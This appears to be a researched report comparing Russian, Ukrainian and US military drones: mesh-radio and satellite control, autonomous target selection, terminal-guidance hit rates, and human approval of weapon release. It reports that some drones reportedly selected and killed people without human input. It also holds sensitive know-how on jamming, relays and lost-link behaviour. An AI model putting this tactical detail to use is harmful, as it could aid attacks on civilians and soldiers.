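Defence24 says that Russia then went back to mobile networks. Most other accounts say it switched to mesh radios, which is more convincing because attacks under live video control continued, and mobile networks had not supported those before. *Дрони стають мережею* (Herts, 2026), an abridged Ukrainian translation of the KI Insights study, says at one point that Russia began using mesh modems after losing Starlink. But it also says many Russian drones had used them since 2025, so losing Starlink sped up a change already under way.

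| | Mobile network | Mesh radio | Starlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the signal | Ukrainian phone masts | Ground stations and other drones | Satellites |
| Typical use on Gerans | Reporting position, perhaps still pictures | Live video and steering | Live video and steering |
| Reach | Wherever there is phone coverage | About 150 to 175 km | Much of the planet |
| Price of the equipment | Not given | $2,000 to $12,000 | Just over $400 for the cheaper terminals |
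| Main weakness | Unsuited to continuous piloting | Delay, and the need for enough relays | The company can cut it off |

KI Insights puts the range at 150 to 175 kilometres and says it has roughly doubled in a year. That growth rate is doubtful, since the video from the Chernihiv region already showed operators attacking at about 140 kilometres in 2025. The study's best example is a strike on a gas facility in the Poltava region on 17 July 2026, when a Russian unit piloted a Geran about 125 kilometres from Russian-held territory.

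Russia has since widened the network. In August 2026 Beskrestnov described the first case of Russian operators controlling Molniya drones, a cheap fixed-wing type, through Gerberas. A licensing restriction had prevented this until then, according to Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types*. A Molniya with a mesh radio costs about $4,000 to $5,000, so Russia can afford to use one just to relay another drone's signal.

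By late summer jet-powered drones were flying over Kyiv almost constantly. On 29 September Russian forces released video of a strike on the city's Inkom business centre. Beskrestnov said that a Geran-5 had hit the building while a second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming. Moroziuk quotes him as ruling out secret satellites and Russian agents. But on 3 October he had suggested that Russia might have hidden relays inside the city, according to *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). A circling drone better explains the Inkom strike because it also accounts for the footage from above. *INSIDE THE RADIO RELAYS GUIDING RUSSIAN DRONES OVER KYIV* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) describes hidden relays as credible but the public information about them as limited.

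The presence of Russian relays in Belarus is also disputed. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in December 2025 that Russia had put equipment on the roofs of apartment blocks near the border. The Belarusian government denies this. Ihnat said in October 2026 that relays there were quite possible but that Ukraine still had to prove it officially, according to 24 Kanal's *Дрони обмінюються сигналами між собою* (2026).

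Ukraine responded by trying to jam the mesh frequencies across all of Kyiv, using equipment at hundreds of sites. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2 November 2026) reports that the system forced Russia to pause, modify its drones and look for other methods. This account also comes from Beskrestnov, who had an interest in announcing a success.

A Geran that loses its control link over a city still has its original navigation, so it could presumably fly on to stored coordinates and become a pre-programmed weapon again. A Seeker that had already locked on would finish its attack. If the operator was still looking for a target when the jamming began, the outcome depends on lost-link behaviour that neither Safronov nor Moroziuk describes.

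### The evidence that the V2U chose its own targets

The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres, cruises at 60 km/h and carries a warhead of up to three kilograms. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes the strongest public case for its autonomy, concluding that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with the outside. This is part of the evidence that the later drones operated autonomously. If the specialists who examined them missed nothing, no operator could have steered them, approved their targets or called them back.

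The lack of a control link doesn't show who chose the targets, since the Geran of 2022 also had no link and went where a person had sent it. The V2U's computer and software are more important evidence. The drone carries a commercial processor from the American company Nvidia. The processor alone would prove little, because a drone that flies without satellite navigation may need one just to compare the ground with stored images. But the V2U also reportedly runs a neural network that detects objects in video, and Ukrainian military intelligence says its software handles orientation as well as "target search and selection", according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Software that looks for vehicles and people is harder to explain unless the drone uses the results.

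CSIS reports that the drones flew in formation in groups of six or seven, and that when air defences hit one, the others took evasive action and regrouped. Painted marks on the wings may let the drones recognise each other by camera, though CSIS cannot confirm this. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked together.

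The seven drones in the May attack may have had modems, because the attack took place before the June and July interceptions, when V2Us still had them. If the drones had carried no link, the attack would be the best evidence. Luftlage notes that mobile networks can give operators temporary control of some types of drone, even if they suit the Geran badly. With such a link, an operator who saw the vehicles on a screen could have ordered the change of course. CSIS does not explain how investigators established the original plan or ruled out such an order.

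It is also uncertain whether a V2U has selected and killed civilians by itself. CSIS says that Russia has continued to develop and use the drone despite civilian casualties, but it gives no number and does not tie any death to a V2U without a modem. Based on the published evidence, the V2U could probably select and kill people by itself by the autumn of 2025, but an operator may have played some part in a deadly attack that spring.

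CSIS's discussion of another Russian drone, the Lancet, suggests that it can be hard to tell from a drone's flight whether AI or a person is steering. Reports credited the Lancet's AI with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one such attack thought the flight path looked more like a person steering. If experts can disagree about clear footage of one drone, a description of seven drones circling cannot establish whether AI or a person was in control.

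### A modem on the V2U

On 26 February 2026, Beskrestnov reported a mesh modem on a V2U. Russia was using similar devices on the Gerbera, the Shahed and other drones, and Militarnyi explains that they allow real-time control. CSIS's study discusses events as late as March 2026, but its account of the V2U's radios stops in November 2025. It therefore presents the removal of the modem as a "clear transition" to full autonomy, although Russia had already put a modem back on at least one V2U.

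The modem shows that this V2U could exchange data with other radios, but not what kind of data. An operator might have steered the drone or approved a target that its software had found. The drone might also have sent back pictures without receiving orders, shared information with other V2Us, or relayed signals for a Geran. All of these are plausible, because Russia has used mesh radios on other drones for control, scouting and relaying.

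A V2U with a new radio may still have its old software. If it can still search for and select targets, adding a link could make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Alternatively, it could let the operator select targets in one mode and select them itself in another after losing the signal. The Pentagon would still class that drone as autonomous.

One modem is also weak evidence about the rest of the fleet. Russia may have refitted every V2U with a radio, or only a few. Still, the find weakens any assumption that Russia gave up operator control for good. Russia most likely removed the first modem because Ukraine could interfere with mobile connections, and a mesh radio was harder to jam. If so, Russian engineers accepted a drone that acted alone while their links were poor, and restored the connection once they had a better one.

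### What wreckage can establish

Taking a drone apart is a good way to learn what it could do. Ukrainian specialists have a practical reason to be accurate, because their army will use their findings to design its next jammer. But the method has limits that matter more for the V2U than for the Geran.

Specialists can examine only the drones that survive in good enough condition. Ihnat warned that drones that look the same outside can differ inside, so a sample of wrecks may miss a rare version or make it seem typical. Official descriptions of parts also need checking, because Zayakin and Ryan X found that the Ukrainian military intelligence website had confused two similar Chinese modems. That mistake does not affect the conclusion that the drones had mesh links.

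Proving that a drone was built without a modem is harder still, because a missing modem may have burned, broken off or disappeared after the crash. Theft is plausible, since people sell captured modems on Ukrainian auction sites, and KI Insights used those sales as data for its study. Several intact V2Us with no antennas or wiring for a radio would settle the doubt. CSIS reports that specialists found no communication components but does not say how many drones they examined or in what condition.

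Ukraine is also describing an enemy's weapons, and stories about Russian killer robots may help it win support. Many of the articles repeat posts by one man, Beskrestnov, so their number can overstate how much independent evidence there is. He is the source for the first Shahed with live video, the film from Chernihiv, the V2U's mesh modem, the relay over the Inkom centre and the jamming of Kyiv.

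Other sources also confirm that the Geran can be controlled remotely. Russian channels publish the video that its operators see, and Russian commentators openly discuss its mesh radios. The Insider's investigators, posing as a Russian military supplier, obtained an invoice from a Chinese manufacturer for 500 modems identical to one from a downed Gerbera. Remote control of the Geran is about as well established as any fact about a weapon in current use can be.

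The V2U has nothing comparable. CSIS's researchers followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, but their finding that the V2U operates autonomously rests on Ukrainian examination of captured drones. As with the Kargu-2, showing that a V2U selected a particular target itself would require its software logs and proof that no command reached it.

### What an operator can do with a link

In 2022, crews could not call off a Geran after launch, even if they learned that the target was a school or that the soldiers there had left. An operator with live video and a control link can notice an ambulance at the target, steer away and look for an empty place to crash the drone. Someone also has to decide to continue the attack, and the video may preserve what that person saw. However, a long chain of relays delays the video, so a person who runs into view in the last second may appear on screen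 too late for the operator to steer away.

The same picture also helps an operator kill people who are moving. The earlier Geran endangered anyone near its coordinates, but it was hard to use against drivers and soldiers who kept moving. With the picture, an operator can search a road, pick out a car and follow it. Moroziuk describes operators using remotely piloted drones to hunt for civilian infrastructure in Kyiv and terrorise its residents. The fire team in the Chernihiv region had been driving around to shoot such drones down when an operator steered one into its vehicle.

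## Ukrainian first-person-view drones: control passing between pilot and machine

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Ukrainian forces hit 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month with them in 2025, according to a Kyiv School of Economics study. Pilots control ordinary FPVs remotely until impact, but since 2024 a growing number of FPVs have carried a small computer that takes over for the last few hundred metres, where Russian jamming often cuts the control link. Control passes from pilot to computer during the attack, either because the pilot chooses to hand over or because jamming forces the change.

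### One attack, step by step

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance computer called the TFL-1. A pilot with the call sign Professor steered the drone with a control stick and picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat it would have carried an explosive.

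Video from a real attack, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted, shows how jamming complicates the transfer of control. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, warnings of a lost signal appeared several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, the screen showed that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flew at the target without further input. If the intercepted picture continued during the warnings, the jamming had probably blocked the pilot's commands but not the video, which would let a pilot watch an attack without being able to change it.

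| Point in the flight | Who steers | Who chooses the target | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and search | The pilot | Nobody has yet | The drone may hold its course for a while, but it has nothing to attack |
| Lock | The pilot, then the software | The pilot | The attack goes ahead |
| Last 400 to 500 metres | The software | The pilot has already chosen | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it |

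What the drone does when it loses its link depends on when the jamming starts. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, reports that the TFL-1 has a cruise mode, in which a jammed drone continues along its path until the pilot regains control. Only the navigation is autonomous in this mode. If the link fails before the software has a target to follow, the mission fails unless the link returns.

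Because the pilot selects the target, a drone used in this way is a semi-autonomous weapon system, like the Switchblade 600. The pilot's choice may still depend heavily on the software. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software can pick out targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, and that soldiers can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day. At a kilometre, a novice may lock on to a shape mainly because the software has labelled it a vehicle, much as Patriot crews accepted what their screens showed. However, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres.

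Control can also return to the pilot. The Fourth Law's TFL-2, launched in 2025, is a module for drones that drop bombs. Once the operator designates a target, the module tracks it, guides the drone and releases the bomb at the right moment. The drone then climbs away and the operator flies it home.

### Sixteen seconds without a pilot

A drone flying at 25 metres per second that locks on from 400 metres away will hit its target 16 seconds later. If jamming blocks the pilot's commands throughout, nobody can call off the attack. In 16 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 24 metres, enough to get from a house to a car. A van doing 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres, perhaps from an empty road into a village. The soldiers inside could also stop and surrender. The software would keep following the van in either case, because its task is to track an object, and the pilot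 decided to attack before any of this happened.

Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the pilot of an FPV has at least seen the target a few seconds before losing control of the attack. The module also takes away little control if the link was going to fail anyway. Commanders are then choosing between an attack that nobody can stop and one in which the jammed drone will probably miss or crash.

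If the link survives, the pilot may be able to take back control, since CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions. How much control a pilot has after the drone locks on to a target can therefore depend on whether a Russian jammer is nearby.

A tracker can also slip from the chosen target to another object. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The same error could send a drone into an ambulance. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in 2025 that trees could confuse the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

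A slip is a malfunction, like a missile losing its lock, though it makes blame harder to assign. It does not turn the drone into an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, which depends on what the weapon is meant to engage. The case is less clear if the software searches for a target it has lost. Suppose a truck disappears behind trees, and the drone searches for a truck and finds a different one. The software has then, in practice, selected a target. The Kyiv School of Economics lists automatic reacquisition of targets among the functions Ukrainian teams are working on. A pilot might notice the switch in time to intervene, but could do nothing if the link were jammed.

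### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The best-known figure for the TFL-1 is a rise in hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, which summarises an investigation by the Kyiv Independent, attributes it to "preliminary data from one brigade". The article does not name the brigade or give the number of flights counted.

Other figures come from CSIS's interviews and from Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays reporting by Le Monde.

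| Result | Who reported it | Number of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate up from 20% to 80% | One unnamed brigade | Not given |
| Success rate up from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS, drawing on interviews with officials and manufacturers | Not given |
| All hit | An unnamed front-line unit, in its first launches | 10 |
| About half succeeded | A pilot in the 412th Nemesis brigade | 20 |
| Success rate 2 to 4 times higher | The Fourth Law | Not given |

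CSIS's figures resemble the brigade's but provide limited support for them, because they cover drones with autonomous navigation in general. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a precise point. It says that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine, but this may be the same claim in another form, since a rise in the success rate from 12 to 75 per cent would have roughly that effect.

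The Nemesis result is the most informative because it comes from a named unit and counts failures as well as hits. It fits badly with both the 20 per cent and the 80 per cent in the famous claim. The chance of ten or fewer hits in twenty attacks would be about 1 in 400 if the true hit rate were 80 per cent, and the chance of ten or more would be about the same if it were 20 per cent. The brigade may have had harder targets, worse weather or less practice than the unit that scored ten out of ten, and twenty attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a hit rate of around half would be a large improvement if 20 per cent is a fair baseline for ordinary FPVs.

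The Fourth Law's range allows for a similar result. Doubling a hit rate of 20 per cent gives 40 per cent, and quadrupling it, the top of the range, gives 80 per cent. A unit whose pilots already hit half their targets could at most double its hit rate.

A unit's reported success rate also depends on which flights it counts. The pilot still has to bring the drone within range of the target before the software can help, and some drones are lost to jamming on the way. A unit that counts only the drones that achieved a lock will report a much higher rate than one that counts every launch. The published figures do not include the units' counting method or separate drones that hit the wrong object from drones that hit nothing.

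No independent body appears to have measured the module's performance. An article in Small Wars Journal (May 2026) still described FPV quadcopters as struggling to be reliably effective, and warned that fragmentary data made it hard to draw firm conclusions. The evidence suggests that the module helps, but there is too little of it to treat 80 per cent as a typical result.

### From unfinished to widespread

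Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone software company Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024. By June, he says, Ukrainian soldiers had largely lost interest because another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and the guidance did not work. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his account fits what soldiers said a year later in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Volkov found it most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see.

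Stepanenko concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Procurement figures support her conclusion. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

Adoption then sped up. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy announced mass production of an FPV with the TFL-1 as standard, Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. Velhan counted around 20 brigades using the module, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported more than 30 formations. The module's low price helped. Velhan puts it at $50 to $100, and The Fourth Law's own FPV, the Lupynis-10, sells for about $480 with the module included.

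By July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described the problem as largely solved. In Axe's account, FPVs were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025. Fixed-wing drones with a range of around 150 miles followed, and they hit Russian supply convoys relentlessly from the spring of 2026. These larger drones had the technology earlier, though. The Kyiv School of Economics had already found terminal guidance on most models of medium-range loitering munition in 2025, and one of Stepanenko's sources said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones while quadcopters were still having trouble. Spring 2026 is probably when Ukraine had enough of the larger drones to sustain a campaign.

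The 2025 doubts and the 2026 enthusiasm can both be accurate, since the software improved and manufacturers built it in at the factory. Soldiers had earlier refused to keep paying for guidance that failed, so widespread use is good evidence that units find the module worth having. But it does not show how often the drones hit their targets, and Axe gives no figure for the share of drones that carry AI targeting.

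Drones that fly farther are more likely to lose the link to their pilots, and they have more to do on their own afterwards. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes medium-range drones used by Ukraine's special forces that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images when weather, terrain or jamming interrupts control. This method does not choose a target. The Kyiv School of Economics listed a real-time link that would let crews cancel a mission or change its target as a promising direction for such drones, which suggests that many crews could not yet do either in 2025.

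### A cable instead of a computer

Fibre-optic control lets the pilot fly the drone remotely until impact, despite jamming. The drone trails a thin glass cable that carries its video and the pilot's commands, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them. If a child runs into the road, a pilot who needs two seconds to notice and turn away can still abort from 50 metres at the speed used above, whereas a jammed pilot lost that chance at 400 metres.

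Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2024 and relied on them to retake most of the territory Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. According to Stepanenko, both armies had trouble with machine vision and turned to fibre instead, and Ukraine rushed to catch up in 2025. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, judged fibre "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations.

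The cable also has drawbacks. If something cuts it, the pilot loses the drone, and drones without a cable can carry heavier payloads. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, told Resilience Media that a shortage of optical fibre was also pushing manufacturers and units towards autonomous drones, which he called cheaper to use and able to fly farther. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no prices in his statement.

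Public evidence on the share of drones that use fibre is just as limited. Stepanenko describes both armies expanding production but gives no percentage. An army may use both kinds of drone, so the growth of AI guidance does not show that fibre use has declined. However, if the shortage led an army to switch from fibre to AI, humans would have less control over the last seconds of an attack without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

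### Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack in June 2025 on air bases deep inside Russia, pilots flew the drones remotely with help from software. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones close to the bases in lorries, but the pilots were too far away to control them by cable.

Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas, a Ukrainian organisation that develops drone technology with soldiers, said AI served "mainly to stabilize the drone in flight and support the operator". It kept the drones on course and under control in difficult conditions, but made no decisions about targets. She described the drones as remotely piloted, with automatic flight functions as a backup. Parked bombers suit this arrangement because they stay in place and planners can choose them in advance.

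Shipovich does not say whether any drone lost its link and finished an attack by itself. If one did so after a person had picked its target aircraft, it would have been semi-autonomous at the end, like a jammed FPV.

### Whether any Ukrainian drone chooses its own targets

Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Most public evidence supports this. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target, and CSIS found that people still made the decisions to engage. DroneXL reports that Ukraine does not allow its long-range drones to choose targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) also describes the drones both armies have fielded as semi-autonomous.

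Some newer systems leave the operator with very little to do. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports a combat trial of an interceptor that automated 95 per cent of the work of shooting down a Shahed. A person still selected the Shahed with a single click. The Decoder reports that with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, an operator marks an area and authorises the attack, and the drones then coordinate which of them will strike and when. If the area contains only one Russian position, the person has in effect chosen the target, but if it contains several and the drones pick among them, the person may have chosen only a place. Tan raised the same problem about scattered tanks.

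The strongest claim of full autonomy comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports his claim that, in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with on-board AI and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also dates the test to about two years before June 2026, but places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which took place in 2023.

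Roman Svitan, a military expert quoted by Komersant Ukrainian, says this "Terminator" mode is software that activates when the drone loses its link, well past the point of return. If he is right, the same drone could be semi-autonomous while its pilot is connected and autonomous a moment after jamming starts. The TFL-1 responds to a lost link very differently, by continuing an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen or keeping the drone flying until control returns.

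The claim is plausible if it describes a small trial. Azhnyuk has said that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy would already be feasible, though he considered mass deployment a long way off. But the claim relies on a developer's word, and developers benefit from seeming advanced. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that drone companies advertise AI partly because it "sounds really cool and sexy". She also said that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but could not reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Ukrainian commanders therefore have a practical reason to keep a pilot choosing the targets on a crowded front line.

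Official denials are also hard to check. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but this cannot be literally true of all its drones, because the defence ministry has certified the TFL-1 for steering in that stage. Both armies also say that commanders make the final choice when battlefield software suggests targets. *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dominican Republic Post, quotes Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, as saying it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true.

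Ukraine has therefore probably tested drones that choose their own targets, and may have killed people with them, but no public evidence establishes that it uses them routinely. The evidence against Russia is stronger because Ukrainian officials examined the wreckage of a drone that had no antenna and killed three civilians at a petrol station in July 2026. No wreckage, video or log from Kokhanovskyi's ten drones has been made public.

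## Uncrewed combat aircraft: autonomous flight and remote weapon release

The US Air Force is buying two types of jet-powered drone that fly most of a mission by themselves but may fire only when a person orders it. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, both for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which aims to send uncrewed aircraft into battle alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. Their operators hardly steer and mainly decide where the aircraft should go and what they should attack, whereas a Ukrainian FPV pilot steers by hand and leaves only the last few hundred metres to the computer.

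### How the two aircraft first flew

General Atomics operated the YFQ-42A from a ground station on its first flight, on 27 August 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. The company called this a "crawl, walk, run" approach that would avoid unnecessary risk and produce data quickly. The magazine contrasts the flight with the semi-autonomous flight of Anduril's YFQ-44A, so a person on the ground probably piloted the YFQ-42A remotely.

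The YFQ-44A flew on 31 October without a remote pilot. An Anduril spokesperson told Janes that an operator launched the aircraft by pressing a button, and that it then followed its flight path and landed on its own. In a statement reproduced in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*, Jason Levin, a senior vice president at Anduril, said that the aircraft adjusted its own throttle and flight controls under an operator who was "on the loop". Levin was describing how the aircraft was flown, and an operator who is on the loop for steering can still be in the loop for firing.

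By February 2026 the YFQ-42A was also taking off and landing at the push of a button, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026).

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May after software changes. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). An armed aircraft's weight and centre of gravity change when it releases a missile, so its autopilot must calculate both correctly throughout the flight. The crash also shows that an operator who controls weapon release cannot necessarily save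 an aircraft whose flight software fails.

### A second layer of software

The programme uses separate software for flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy handles take-off, landing and keeping to a route. Mission autonomy turns a pilot's basic instruction into a series of actions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, 2026). If a pilot told a drone to patrol an area, for example, the mission software could plan the patrol while the flight software kept the aircraft level.

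Collins Aerospace supplies the mission software for General Atomics' aircraft, and Shield AI supplies it for Anduril's. The Air Force requires both software companies to follow a common technical standard so that it can use one company's software on different makers' aircraft.

In February 2026 General Atomics switched on Collins's Sidekick software aboard the YFQ-42A from a ground console, and an operator sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. Later that month Anduril switched software mid-flight on the YFQ-44A. The aircraft flew to a set point, carried out tests under Shield AI's Hivemind, then changed to Anduril's Lattice and repeated the tests before landing.

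*Compliance by Design I*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that trials of switching software in flight help weapons reviewers by producing traceable data on how predictable a system is. That is true for the manoeuvres Anduril tested, but two programs that fly the same test points may behave differently when an enemy does something the tests did not include. An aircraft that can change its software in flight can also change its level of autonomy, with no visible sign from the outside.

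It is unclear which software the Air Force will choose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported in February that the service was not considering Lattice for this first batch of aircraft. Five months later, the YFQ-44A fired its first missile using Lattice. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) listed Anduril among three companies competing to supply the software.

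### Two missiles at digital targets

The Air Force first flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles in February 2026 to see how it handled. Engineers then checked that the aircraft and the missile could exchange data. In July, over the Mojave Desert, the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for shooting down aircraft. Mark Shushnar of Anduril told Breaking Defense that Lattice took in data on a target's position and movement, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft then fired.

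The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. Sources disagree about whether the missile carried a warhead. An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times that it was inert (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). But D'Urso noticed that the missile in the official photograph has a yellow band, which marks an explosive warhead (*YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026).

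The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing a live AIM-120, also at a digital target. It was the first CCA to fire a missile from an internal bay, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). Carrying the missile inside makes the aircraft harder to detect by radar.

These tests show that both aircraft can release a missile on command, but not that either can find an enemy aircraft or tell it from a friendly one, because someone had already defined the target. Patriot's crews and computer failed to recognize friendly aircraft in 2003. Australia's air force used a more realistic target in December 2025, when an AIM-120 fired from a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar drone, hit a real target drone the size of a fighter.

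| Function | Advertised or planned | Demonstrated by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Take-off, route and landing without a remote pilot | Both aircraft, according to their makers |
| Carrying out a mission | Shield AI says its software can respond to unexpected conditions and finish missions "without human intervention" | Test manoeuvres, and more than four hours of following an operator's commands |
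| Finding targets | Anduril says the YFQ-44A "identifies targets and commands effects" | The YFQ-44A's software received a target track |
| Firing | Combat against enemy aircraft | One missile from each aircraft at a digital target |
| Working with crewed fighters | A pilot in a nearby fighter commands the drone | Formation flights, and at least one flight in which an F-22 pilot controlled the Anduril aircraft |

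The last row is changing fastest. In September 2026 the General Atomics aircraft was flying beside an F-35A and an F-15E, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described real teaming trials as still to come. By the end of November, TWZ had reported the first control of the Anduril aircraft from an F-22's cockpit. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force ordered both designs into production in June and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Neither design had fired a missile when the Air Force placed the order.

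### Who approves a shot

The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", according to *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July shot. In 2022 an Air Force official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Live, live, die* (2022) expected that person to be flying nearby and to approve an attack with a button or a mark on a cockpit screen, "at least early on", which suggests that the official thought the arrangement might change. Under the same plan, the drone would already handle take-off, landing, formation flying and routing itself.

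In the July announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, said the tests showed that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". If the pilot specifies a particular enemy aircraft, the drone can manoeuvre into range, pass data to the missile and launch it without further help, and still be a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the pilot specifies only an area and a type of aircraft, and the drone fires at any aircraft that matches, it is an autonomous one. The July test followed the first arrangement, and the rest of the announcement rules out the second.

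Anduril's advertising is as unclear about the approval step for the YFQ-44A as it is for the company's Altius drones. Levin's claim that the YFQ-44A identifies targets could be true whether or not the aircraft waits for approval. The Air Force's announcement does not specify whether the software would block an unapproved shot or only procedure forbids it.

A collaborative combat aircraft's (CCA's) flying can thus become more autonomous over the years without any change in who decides to fire. But the flight software still affects that decision, because the route it picks determines where the drone's sensors point and therefore which aircraft appear on the pilot's screen. If a pilot in a dogfight fires at the one target marked by a drone 50 kilometres ahead, the pilot has made the decision, but the software has narrowed the choice and supplied most of the information. Unlike someone flying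 the drone by hand, the pilot may not know where it hasn't looked.

The drone may also launch its weapon some time after the pilot approves the attack. If the drone needs 40 seconds to get into range, the aircraft it is chasing may turn away or enter a crowded airway in the meantime. The pilot can cancel the attack only if the link still works.

### What an armed aircraft should do without a link

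The July announcement adds that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". No radio link can guarantee this, so engineers have to choose a suitable way for an armed jet to behave when it loses the link. A small quadcopter can land in a field, but a jet fighter cannot stop in mid-air and may be carrying live missiles over a town.

| Lost-link behaviour | When it works best | What it risks |
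|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle at a set place until contact returns | The interruption is short and the airspace is safe | The enemy can predict its path, and it burns the fuel it needs to get home |
| Return: fly a stored route to base | Navigation still works | Friendly air defences may mistake it for an attacker, and false satellite signals may lead it elsewhere |
| Continue the mission | Planners expected jamming and a person has already approved the target | Nobody can cancel the attack if the situation changes |
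| Land, or crash in a chosen place | Fuel is low or the aircraft is damaged | It may kill people on the ground, or leave weapons and secret equipment for the enemy |

Engineers can combine these responses. A drone might circle for three minutes, fly home if contact has not returned, and divert to a nearer airfield if it runs short of fuel. The right choice also depends on where the link fails, because a drone that can safely circle over the Mojave Desert would probably be shot down if it did the same beside an enemy missile battery.

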